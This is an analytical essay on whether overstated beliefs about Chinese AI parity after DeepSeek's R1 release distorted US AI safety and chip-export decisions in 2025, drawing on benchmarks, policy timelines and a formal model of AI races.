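# Did exaggerated beliefs about Chinese AI parity distort US strategic judgment in 2025?

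## What happened in 2025 and what would count as distorted judgment

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a language model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. Within days, American technology shares had fallen sharply, and commentators and officials were arguing over whether China had caught up. The argument continued through 2025, while the Trump administration rewrote American policy on AI safety and AI chip sales to China. Some critics hold that Washington overrated China and made worse decisions as a result. Others reply that Washington had underrated China before R1 and that the alarm was useful.

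### What DeepSeek released and what it claimed

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers and so has a chance to catch its mistakes. OpenAI (2024) introduced this type of model with o1-preview on 12 September 2024 but did not publish most of its method. DeepSeek did publish its method. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained V3, its general language model of December 2024, on problems with checkable answers. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, a program marked them, and training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely. An early version trained only in this way improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. For the final R1, the company added worked examples and more rounds of training to make the output readable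 and the model useful outside mathematics and code.

In its release notice, DeepSeek (2025) called R1's performance "on par with OpenAI-o1". The evidence was mostly from benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that developers use to score and compare models. The table compares R1 with the version of o1 that DeepSeek chose, using the scores Guo and colleagues reported. It also includes scores for o1's successor, o3, from Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*.

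| Benchmark | R1 | o1 (17 December 2024) | o3 (as announced) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, contest mathematics (%) | 79.8 | 79.2 | 96.7 |
| Codeforces, contest programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 | 2727 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software (%) | 49.2 | 48.9 | 71.7 |
| GPQA Diamond, doctoral-level science (%) | 71.5 | 75.7 | – |
| Aider, editing code (%) | 53.3 | 61.7 | – |
| SimpleQA, obscure facts (%) | 30.1 | 47.0 | – |

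"On par" was a fair description of R1's results in contest mathematics and programming. R1 trailed o1 on science questions and code editing, and by a wide margin on factual recall. OpenAI (2024) listed o1's score on the recall test as 42.6, not 47.0, which narrows the gap but does not close it. DeepSeek copied o1's scores from official reports because access to the model from mainland China was difficult. Guo and colleagues also acknowledged that R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, had improved little on V3 in software engineering, and might have been trained on reworded questions from older benchmarks. The claim also had support from outside the company. On 24 January, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, once the site had adjusted for style.

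The version of o1 in the table was 34 days old when R1 matched it. The full o1 had been released on 5 December (VentureBeat, 2024), and the preview a little over four months before R1. The choice of version affects any estimate of capability lag, the number of months between an American model reaching a level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it. On AIME the preview had scored only 42.0, so R1 equalled a model OpenAI had released in December. On GPQA the preview had scored 73.3, which R1 did not reach. R1 was therefore about a month behind on AIME and more than four months behind on GPQA.

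OpenAI presented o3's results on 20 December 2024 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024), a month before R1 appeared. The public could not yet use o3, so R1 did match a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models available at the time, on some tasks, but it did not match the best model OpenAI was known to have.

### Why the price caused alarm

The most widely repeated cost figure was about $5.6 million. It comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and concerns V3, the model on which R1 was built. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of work on Nvidia H800 chips by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million, and stated that this left out earlier research and trial runs. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, pointed out in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025) that the figure was also a marginal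 cost, which did not cover buying the chips, building a data centre or hiring the staff. Nobody outside DeepSeek knew in January what R1 itself had cost. In a later revision of the R1 paper, the company put that at $294,000 on top of the cost of V3.

Even with those exclusions, the figure was startlingly low. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts compared it with an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Users saw a similar gap in prices, with a million tokens (word fragments) of output costing $60 from o1 and $2.19 from R1, according to VentureBeat.

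The alarm came from American assumptions about compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. American companies were spending enormous sums on the theory that better models need more of it. The United States had far more compute than China, and Washington was restricting China's access to chips to preserve that lead. If a few million dollars' worth of chip time could produce a rival to o1, both the spending and the restrictions seemed to be achieving less than people had thought. *DeepSeek* (Froman, 2025), a round-up of views from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recorded several reactions that week. Some called R1 a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Some concluded that chip restrictions had failed or backfired, while others suspected that DeepSeek had used more computing power than it admitted.

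Two other features of R1 shaped the reaction. The first was that DeepSeek released it as an open-weight model, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone could download, run and alter it, and no government could recall it. The second was the question of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. DeepSeek openly distilled R1 into six smaller models. Ball thought it likely that the company had also trained V3 on OpenAI's outputs, since V3 often identified itself as an OpenAI model. Guo and colleagues replied that many web pages in the training data contained answers written by OpenAI models, and that DeepSeek had not deliberately added such material in the last phase of V3's basic training. The dispute affects what can be concluded from R1, because a company that learns from a rival's outputs can come close to the rival without being able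 to overtake it.

### Model parity and chip parity

US export controls forbid the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China or require a licence for it. Since 2022 they have kept Nvidia's best AI chips out of the country. Nvidia responded to the first version of the controls with the H800, a chip weakened just enough to be legal. According to Ball, its performance was very close to that of the chip it replaced. Washington extended the controls to cover the H800 in October 2023, but Roberts says DeepSeek had obtained its H800s before then. Nvidia's next chip for the Chinese market was the weaker H20.

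R1 was developed on American hardware, so model parity and chip parity need to be kept separate. Model parity is the claim that Chinese AI models are as capable as the best American ones. Chip parity is the claim that Chinese AI chips, chiefly Huawei's, match Nvidia's in performance or supply. R1 was evidence for model parity but not for chip parity. In the same week that Ball described R1 as matching o1, he called Chinese chips "no match" for Nvidia's.

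Different decisions lean on different claims. Someone who wants to lift safety rules so that American developers can move faster will appeal to model parity: the rival is level, and there is no time to lose. The case for selling Nvidia chips to China gains most from chip parity, since if Huawei can supply equal chips in quantity, a refusal to sell costs Nvidia revenue and denies China nothing. (A milder case needs no parity today. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long complained, as Fortune (2025) reported, that the controls will encourage Chinese alternatives to grow.)

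Model parity does not clearly imply a particular policy on chips. Rush Doshi, one of the fellows in Froman's round-up, described "hypers", who took R1 as proof that controls were a mistake, and "downplayers", who thought DeepSeek had relied on a covert supply of advanced chips and that controls still worked. Doshi thought the facts, once known, might justify tightening the controls.

### The decisions in dispute

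All of these dates fall in 2025.

- 20 January: President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, one of 78 measures he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025).
- 23 January: Trump made AI "dominance" official policy in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) and asked for an AI Action Plan within 180 days.
- 15 April: Nvidia disclosed new limits on H20 sales to China, which also hit a chip from its competitor AMD, according to Nellis and Freifeld, in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.
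- 13 May: The Commerce Department dropped Biden's worldwide chip-licensing rule, as announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025).
- 3 June: The AI Safety Institute, which tests AI models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under a plan in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025).
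- July: The Senate struck limits on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote noted in Taft's *Executive Order 14148*, a law firm's guide.
- July: The administration published its AI Action Plan.
- July: The administration agreed to license H20 sales to China again.
- December: Trump approved sales to China of the H200, a far stronger Nvidia chip.
- December: Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directed against state AI laws.

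These decisions did not all move policy in the same direction. The April decision tightened the controls. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security paired its repeal with warnings about the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips and of letting American chips train Chinese models.

### When a belief distorts judgment

Plenty of people can hold a false belief without its doing any harm to policy. To show that a belief about China distorted American judgment, a critic has to establish four things about a given decision:

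1. The people who made the decision held the belief.
2. The belief was false, on the evidence available then or on evidence that came later.
3. The belief changed what they decided.
4. The change made the decision worse by their own aims.

It is hard to know what officials believed because the main evidence is their public statements, and an official who already wants looser rules has a reason to describe China as level with the US, whatever he privately thinks. "Close behind" also means something different from "equal", and a person can be alarmed by a rival six months behind without misjudging the gap.

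The test for falsehood uses two dates because overlooking available evidence deserves more blame than believing something that only later testing could refute. The o3 scores were public a month before R1, so anyone who concluded in January that China had matched the best American work was overlooking available evidence. An official whose belief was refuted only by later testing made an honest mistake, though possibly a serious one. It also matters what the belief replaced. Ball recalled that when o1 appeared, many observers assumed OpenAI's method was years ahead of any foreign competitor's, and R1 showed that they were wrong. Someone who had thought China was years behind and then decided it was level, when it was actually some months behind, may have replaced a large error with a smaller one.

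The belief changed US decisions only if officials would have acted differently without it. Trump revoked Biden's order on the day DeepSeek released R1, a week before the markets reacted, so the shock over R1 is very unlikely to have caused the revocation, though an older worry about China might have. The shock could have influenced decisions later in the year, but the timing does not prove that it did. Nor does an official's mention of China as a reason, since officials sometimes give a convenient argument rather than the one that persuaded them.

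The requirement about aims separates an error of judgment from a policy somebody dislikes. In Executive Order 14179, Trump set the goal of keeping and extending American dominance in AI to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Announcing the May repeal, the under secretary of commerce, Jeffery Kessler, spoke of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Officials' decisions should be judged against these aims. A person who thinks the government should oversee the safety of powerful models will object to the January revocation however advanced Chinese AI is, and benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement, because it is about how much risk to accept and who should decide. The revocation was an error of judgment only if a false belief led officials to it and it set back the dominance, prosperity or security they wanted.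 Likewise, a hawk who welcomes tighter chip controls can't excuse a false belief just because it led to them.

Officials' aims can also conflict, most obviously over chip sales to China. These sales earn money for an American company and may keep Chinese developers dependent on its products, but they also give those developers compute. An official who understands all of this and approves a sale has made a tradeoff, though others may think it a bad one. If he approves it because he wrongly believes Huawei's chips are already as good and as plentiful as Nvidia's, he has misjudged how much the sale gives China.

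## The case that overstated parity misled Washington

Two groups of critics say that Washington misjudged China in 2025, but they disagree about the mistake. Critics of the AI race say that American companies and officials used the image of a neck-and-neck rival to justify removing safeguards and not cooperating with Beijing. Advocates of tight chip controls accept that the rivalry is real. Two of them, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, and Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, say that people exaggerated Chinese strength, especially in chips, and that the United States then gave away a real advantage.

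The two groups also see the chip controls differently. In a Johns Hopkins debate that IT Brief New Zealand covered, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, defended the controls by quoting DeepSeek's chief executive: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an article by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke in The Wire China, notes that some American experts think the same controls have made it harder to work with China on AI governance.

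Neither group's argument depends on Chinese models being worse than people thought. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke credit two Chinese models of 2024, Zhipu's GLM-4 and DeepSeek's V3, with "matching Western frontier performance". They say it is false that China is trying to win a race. McGuire and Moolenaar mainly attack the claim of chip parity. A person can accept model parity and reject the other two beliefs, so anyone who says that a false belief misled Washington has to specify which one.

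### Is China in the race?

The race is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or outperforms people at most cognitive tasks. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, made his fuller argument in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes at length. "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win," he wrote. In his view, almost everyone who promotes the strong version of the race story is in the West, and many of them stand to gain investment or lighter regulation from it. The companies that really are racing to AGI are mostly American, and they are racing each other. He still thinks it plausible that AI will at some point allow a leader to hold its advantage indefinitely.

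Much of the evidence about Chinese policy comes from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a May 2026 investigation that draws on research Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not an independent check on his claims. China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, concentrates on spreading AI through industry and does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, China says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would need. The Chinese AI company Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

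Published plans are better evidence of what Beijing funds than of what its leaders privately want, and the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want AGI. Still, the evidence counts heavily against the idea of a Chinese Manhattan Project. It has little bearing on how good Chinese models are, because a company can build an excellent model even if its government is not in a race.

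### Who used the race story

Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced its goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 advice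 on Trump's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright limits on training data.

This history is good evidence that companies found racing rhetoric useful, but it counts against the idea that R1 changed much. The companies had been making the argument for more than seven years before DeepSeek released the model, including in years when hardly anyone thought China was level. They only had to say that China might overtake the US, which can be said of any rival. A record of lobbying also doesn't establish why officials agreed. The investigation's clearest link between R1 and a decision is a remark by David Sacks, then the White House AI czar (and a different Sacks), who said R1 showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's AI order. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) dates the remark to 27 January, a week after the revocation,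 so Sacks was justifying a decision already made.

A self-interested claim can still be true, and both sides of this debate have interests at stake. Transformer disclosed that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, had also funded two research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking on AI and China.

The evidence that race rhetoric blocked cooperation is weaker. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that the story of a race could encourage people to cut corners on safety even without a real race. Transformer reports a roughly similar case from a July 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant complained that the Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. But this was a single remark, and by May 2026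 the two governments were reportedly considering official talks on AI, so the rhetoric had not permanently prevented cooperation.

### Abiri's case against trading safety for speed

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, asks whether deregulation would help a country win the AI race, setting aside whether the race is real. He criticizes what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that each month gained is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a country should win first and write the rules afterwards. Abiri argues that this trade-off makes sense only if three assumptions are all true.

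The first claim is that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri disputes this with figures from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. The gaps narrowed even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and, in 2024, nearly twelve times its private AI investment. Abiri's explanation is that know-how leaks because costs fall quickly, developers publish their models, and researchers change jobs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) similarly argue in *Against racing to AGI* that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward.

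Defenders of speed can reasonably reply that although each advance may spread within months, a leader who keeps advancing can stay that many months ahead for years. Abiri's argument depends on the gap itself closing, and user votes on chatbot responses and a knowledge test on which leading models score near the maximum are weak evidence of that.

The second assumption is that regulation slows developers enough to matter. Sacks had written that Biden's order "hamstrung" American companies without considering whether China would do the same to its own. His answer was "Obviously not". This was wrong and easy to check. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, with security assessments before public release. Abiri also cites the British financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised trial scheme, which cut the average time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the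 median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress reformed the process.

These examples show that a well-run regulator can be quick, but not that AI rules have no drawbacks. Abiri himself reports that the Chinese assessment held back Baidu's ERNIE-Bot for roughly six months, which is a long delay if American developers are only months ahead. He concedes that bad rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank banking law, but argues that how rules are designed matters more than whether to regulate.

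The third assumption is that getting there first without safeguards makes a country safer on balance. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe at every time horizon. In the near term, weak rules leave cyberattacks and mass disinformation unchecked. Later, models could help small groups make biological weapons. In the long run, rivals hurrying towards AGI could deploy systems that nobody controls. He calls this race "mutually assured deregulation", because each country's haste gives the other a reason to hurry. He sees some of this in Beijing too, where regulators dropped a blanket licensing requirement from their draft AI rules in 2023, though they kept security assessments and political censorship.

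Abiri's argument depends on Chinese models being close to American ones, and he does not claim that Washington overrated them. If Chinese developers were far behind and staying there, the first assumption would be much more plausible and the case for speed would be stronger. He accuses officials of drawing a bad conclusion from a roughly true belief, and a report that China was further behind than they thought would not have corrected that reasoning.

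### How a narrow gap reduces safety

Race critics need to explain why a close rival should make people careless, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple mathematical explanation. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a ceiling, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

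A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth at most about *s* − Δ to it, whereas letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking stops being worthwhile when *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*. So the leader sets

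*s* = Δ/*e*

or takes full precautions if the gap is at least as large as the enmity.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a gap of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent. If the gap shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.25 and the chance of disaster rises to 75 percent. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases, so the added risk comes entirely from the second team being closer.

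Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams who know the gap know it correctly, but their formula can also be applied when the leader misjudges it. If the leader is really 0.6 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it cuts its safety to 0.25 and triples the risk of disaster for everybody to hold off a rival who had no good reason to try to overtake. This is the mistake race critics complain about. If the gap is really 0.2 and the leader thinks it is 0.6, the leader sets its safety at 0.75 and the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.55. In this model, that mistake mainly hurts the leader, who loses the race, while the risk of disaster, about 45 percent, is lower than if the leader had judged the gap correctly.

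The paper's more surprising result is that knowing about capabilities raises the risk of disaster. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities ranging up to 2, its formulas give no risk when the teams know nobody's capability, even their own. The risk is one third when each knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent when each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win. If it also knows its rival's capability, it takes risks whenever the two are close, however strong they both are. Knowing nothing is always safest, but the order of the other two cases can reverse when enmity and the ceiling on capability are low. By publishing R1 and its method, DeepSeek gave American companies information about a rival's capability.

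### Where the model does not fit 2025

The model assumes a race in which the first to finish takes the prize. Nobody won such a race in 2025, and not all leading officials expected to. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, according to Transformer. For David Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". By that definition, the race is a contest for customers, in which a company can be second one quarter and first the next. Such a contest can still push companies to hurry, but the formula doesn't measure how much.

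It also matters who the runner-up is. When capabilities are known, the leader in the model responds only to the team directly behind it. OpenAI already had close American rivals in January 2025. On Chatbot Arena, R1 shared first place with models from OpenAI and Google, so the gap at the top would have been narrow even without DeepSeek. A Chinese competitor adds pressure only if it is closer than the American ones, or if people mind a Chinese victory much more than a Google victory. The second condition is plausible, but Armstrong and colleagues assume the same enmity between every pair of teams.

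The teams in the model choose their own safety levels, and more safety slows them down. In 2025 companies made most of those choices, within rules that governments could tighten or relax. Abiri also denies that safety has to slow development much. If he is right, the model's pressure to neglect safety largely disappears, so a critic of the race can't rely fully on both arguments.

Finally, the model treats capabilities as fixed, while Washington was trying to change them. Chip controls widen the gap, which makes the leader safer under the formula, so advocates of controls can use the race critics' own model to argue that controls improve safety. The race critics can reply that controls also increase enmity. If the gap widens from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the leader's safety stays at one third. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about which effect is bigger,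 and nobody has measured either.

Newer models address some of these problems. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two sides that each fear the other will move first. A disaster would hurt both of them whoever caused it, so the risk doesn't affect when they choose to move, and they race anyway. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change their speed at any date. They are more likely to hold back if they are patient, if the hazard is greater and if safety research moves faster. But under one simple assumption about how danger grows, racing remains an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can. Neither result depends on a mistake about the other side, so better intelligence about China may not be enough to stop a race.

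### The missile gap

The favourite historical comparison is with the "missile gap". After Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. A US National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958 judged that Moscow could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but the United States was actually ahead. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war planning, said the 1961 estimate found four Soviet missiles against about 40 American ones, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. The declassified estimate of September 1961 gives a higher range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers, which still left the United States ahead.

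The 1958 figures described what Soviet factories could produce, but alarmed readers took them as a forecast of what Moscow would build. Critics of the AI race framing see a similar mistake in inferring from China's ability to build strong models that it intends to win a race to AGI. The Bulletin's article made the same comparison about talk of an "AI gap" before R1's release, and cited researcher Missy Cummings's warning that a country can fake progress in AI fairly easily.

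The missile gap is a poor comparison for Chinese models, though. The Soviet force was far smaller than estimated, while R1 was only months behind OpenAI. Ordinary people could also download R1 and try it. Only a few officials saw the intelligence on Soviet missiles, and the true figures stayed secret for years. American officials therefore had less excuse for a lasting mistake in 2025.

The comparison works better for computing power, where Abiri's ratio of about ten to one happens to match Ellsberg's for missiles. Anyone who concluded from R1 that China had caught up in AI as a whole, including chips, made the same kind of error as Americans who believed in the missile gap in the 1950s. But those Americans responded by building more missiles, whereas in 2025 Washington sped up its own AI development and also agreed to sell advanced chips to China, the rival it said it was racing.

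### A rival can be behind and still be racing

Some people accept that China was behind but deny that the gap is decisive. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, described Chinese AI efforts as "doggedly in pursuit", sometimes closer to the American models and sometimes further away. Wang doubts that the race has a finish line, but expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, also calls the competition real but disputes that the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage.

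This is a strong reply to the claim that there is no race if China lags. Under the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader starts cutting safety once its lead is smaller than the enmity between the competitors, even if they are not equal. An official in 2025 could have accurately said that China was six months behind and gaining, and called for urgency on that basis.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument concerns what China is trying to do, so it withstands the reply better than a simple complaint about exaggerated benchmarks would. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" and warn the United States against provoking it into starting. If they are right, Washington risked creating the competitor it feared. Advocates of chip controls can accept the whole reply,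 because a shipment of Nvidia chips would make the most difference to a rival that is close behind and short of compute.

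## The case that the alarm corrected complacency

Someone can accept that R1 fell short of the best American models and still think the scare did the United States good. On this view, people in Washington believed before January 2025 that the United States led China by years, and the shock pushed companies and officials to fix weaknesses they had neglected. The argument requires evidence that there was complacency and that the alarm reduced it.

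### How far ahead Americans thought they were

The best-documented estimate of the American lead came from Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and former chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Before the 2024 election, having just visited China, he told TIME that the country was "two to three years behind". CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition* records him giving Bloomberg the same figure and saying that in his world such a lead was "an eternity". The estimate was circulating by May 2024, when Analytics India Magazine's *US is Two to Three Years Ahead of China in AI* reported it alongside his warning that premature regulation could hurt American competitiveness.

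Schmidt did not take the lead for granted, and told TIME that China would catch up "if we stop running". He also changed his mind before R1 appeared. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Says U.S. Trails China in AI Development* (Mao and Patel, 2024) reported that he told a Harvard audience on 18 November 2024 that the United States was falling behind. In another Bloomberg interview, which CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on AI competition* does not date, he said Chinese developers had just released rivals to the best American models, "which I never thought would be possible". He mentioned Alibaba's Qwen but not DeepSeek.

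In about six months, a very well-informed man went from believing the US led by years to believing it was behind. He was right to abandon his old estimate, but his new one went too far. He even told the Harvard audience that Chinese firms had matched American hardware with powerful chips of their own, a claim Ball rejected two months later.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, said in a podcast recorded in July that Washington had similarly thought the United States was "really far ahead" in language models (Hoover Institution, 2025). According to Zegart, R1 surprised investors and the CIA but not Stanford's AI faculty, who had followed DeepSeek for a couple of years. Her interviewer, the China specialist Elizabeth Economy, had noticed at a meeting in California that R1 had surprised the China experts but not the people from AI companies.

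Zegart was speaking with hindsight and gave no evidence for what the CIA had believed. Katrina Mulligan, who handles OpenAI's relations with military and intelligence officials, gave a more specific account at a conference in June 2025 (The Washington Times, 2025). Before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, her team told senior officials, including some on the National Security Council, that the company was four to six months ahead of its competitors. R1 arrived a little over four months after o1-preview, within that estimate, but OpenAI had expected an American company to catch up first. "It was a Chinese lab," Mulligan said, calling the moment "jarring" for the company and the government.

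So the complacency was real but fairly narrow. Officials in Washington already felt urgency about China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. Some officials even had an accurate idea of how soon someone would match o1. But they lacked knowledge of particular Chinese companies, which academics and engineers could have given them.

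### Fast imitation and Chinese talent

Ball argues that DeepSeek caught up so quickly because the idea behind o1 was relatively simple. The training method consists of a few algorithms, and in its early stages it did not need enormous amounts of compute. He wrote that discovery "can be neither export controlled nor monopolized".

Zegart pointed out that much of the ability to build these models is in people's heads, so governments cannot guard it as they guard nuclear material. She had leaned towards pausing and protecting American work, but after R1 she thought that was misguided and wanted the United States to race faster so that it could set standards and norms.

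Abiri draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact, arguing that a burst of speed gains very little if know-how leaks within months. Zegart's answer depends on her view that DeepSeek "clarified what race we're in". She thinks countries are competing to get others to adopt their platforms, and that inventing the best model first matters less. A country could win that race with models that are cheap, good and easy to modify. That is a reason to spread American models widely, but it doesn't obviously support hurrying the most advanced ones.

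The imitation was fast whether or not it used distillation, but it is weaker evidence of strong Chinese research if it relied heavily on distillation. Zegart said DeepSeek matched OpenAI without access to its work, while Ball suspected distillation. The same dispute returned in July 2026, when White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the Chinese company Moonshot had distilled an Anthropic model to develop Kimi K3. A Moonshot executive had denied such accusations, according to Egypt Independent.

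Zegart's most original evidence is about the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's five papers. She and an assistant found detailed records for 201 of them. Some 98 percent had significant training in China, and more than half had never trained anywhere else. Only 49 had spent time in the United States, most of them for a single year. Compared with the OpenAI researchers credited on one paper, the DeepSeek group relied less on a few heavily cited stars, and its typical researcher was stronger.

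One successful company can't represent Chinese research as a whole, and a comparison with one OpenAI paper is weak evidence. The figures still count against the comfortable belief that China's best AI researchers must come through American universities. Zegart wanted Washington to respond with better school mathematics, more competition for foreign talent, and public computing power for universities. After five months, the alarm had changed very little about the weakness she had studied most closely. When she spoke, a bill to provide the computing power had stalled, and federal support for university research was falling.

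### Ball's case for a limited correction

Ball published his essay on 28 January 2025, the day after Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent. He asked whether R1 showed that export controls had failed or that the American lead had gone, and answered "a decisive no". In his view, the controls could never stop one Chinese company from reaching one benchmark score, especially when distillation is cheap, but they could limit how many people China can serve with AI. He thought most of the economic and military benefit comes from running models at that scale. He also expected the gap to widen again as Nvidia's newer chips reached American data centres.

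Ball did find fault with the American approach to open-weight models. Meta was the only American company releasing frontier models with open weights, and he thought Washington derided it for this as often as it applauded. In 2024 Congress had come close to passing the ENFORCE Act, which would have let the Commerce Department ban the release of such models. Ball argued that open models allow outside researchers to study safety, suit businesses and agencies that cannot send data to another company, and spread a country's technology abroad. He thought these benefits outweighed the risks only until models could do something like carry out large autonomous cyberattacks, which R1 could not.

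Ball was even more troubled by state regulation, with analysts expecting as many as a thousand AI bills in 2025. R1 is much weaker support for this complaint. DeepSeek's success had no bearing on whether a bill in Texas was badly drafted, although a closer rival would make any delay the bill caused more harmful. Ball had a case against the bills, but it would have been nearly the same without R1.

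*DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, by Yasir Atalan of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, was similarly measured. Atalan wrote that the gap was narrower than people had assumed but that R1 was not a Sputnik moment, partly because DeepSeek still relied on American hardware. He recommended tax credits for open-source AI, narrower and better-enforced chip controls, and public testing of models for bias. Both men had learned something from R1 within weeks of its release without having to believe that China had caught up.

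### What improved after R1

OpenAI's return to open-weight models has the clearest connection to DeepSeek. Less than two weeks after R1 came out, Sam Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had "been on the wrong side of history" about releasing weights, though he added that not everyone at the company agreed and that it was "not our current highest priority" (full answer recorded by Willison). Six months later, on 5 August, the company published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had not released the weights of a language model since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

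When OpenAI released its open models, Altman said that without an American release the world would be "mostly built on Chinese open source models", according to NDTV's *OpenAI CEO Sounds Alarm On China's Next-Gen AI Advances*. He said this concern "loomed large" in the decision but "wasn't the only" factor. Industry insiders had told Fortune much the same in April. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI's shrinking lead over all its competitors made a wholly closed approach harder to justify.

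So DeepSeek probably brought the release forward, and the release may not have happened without it. But Altman worried about which models people would build on. That worry was reasonable even if Chinese models did not equal OpenAI's best, because many developers will accept a somewhat weaker model if they can download it for free.

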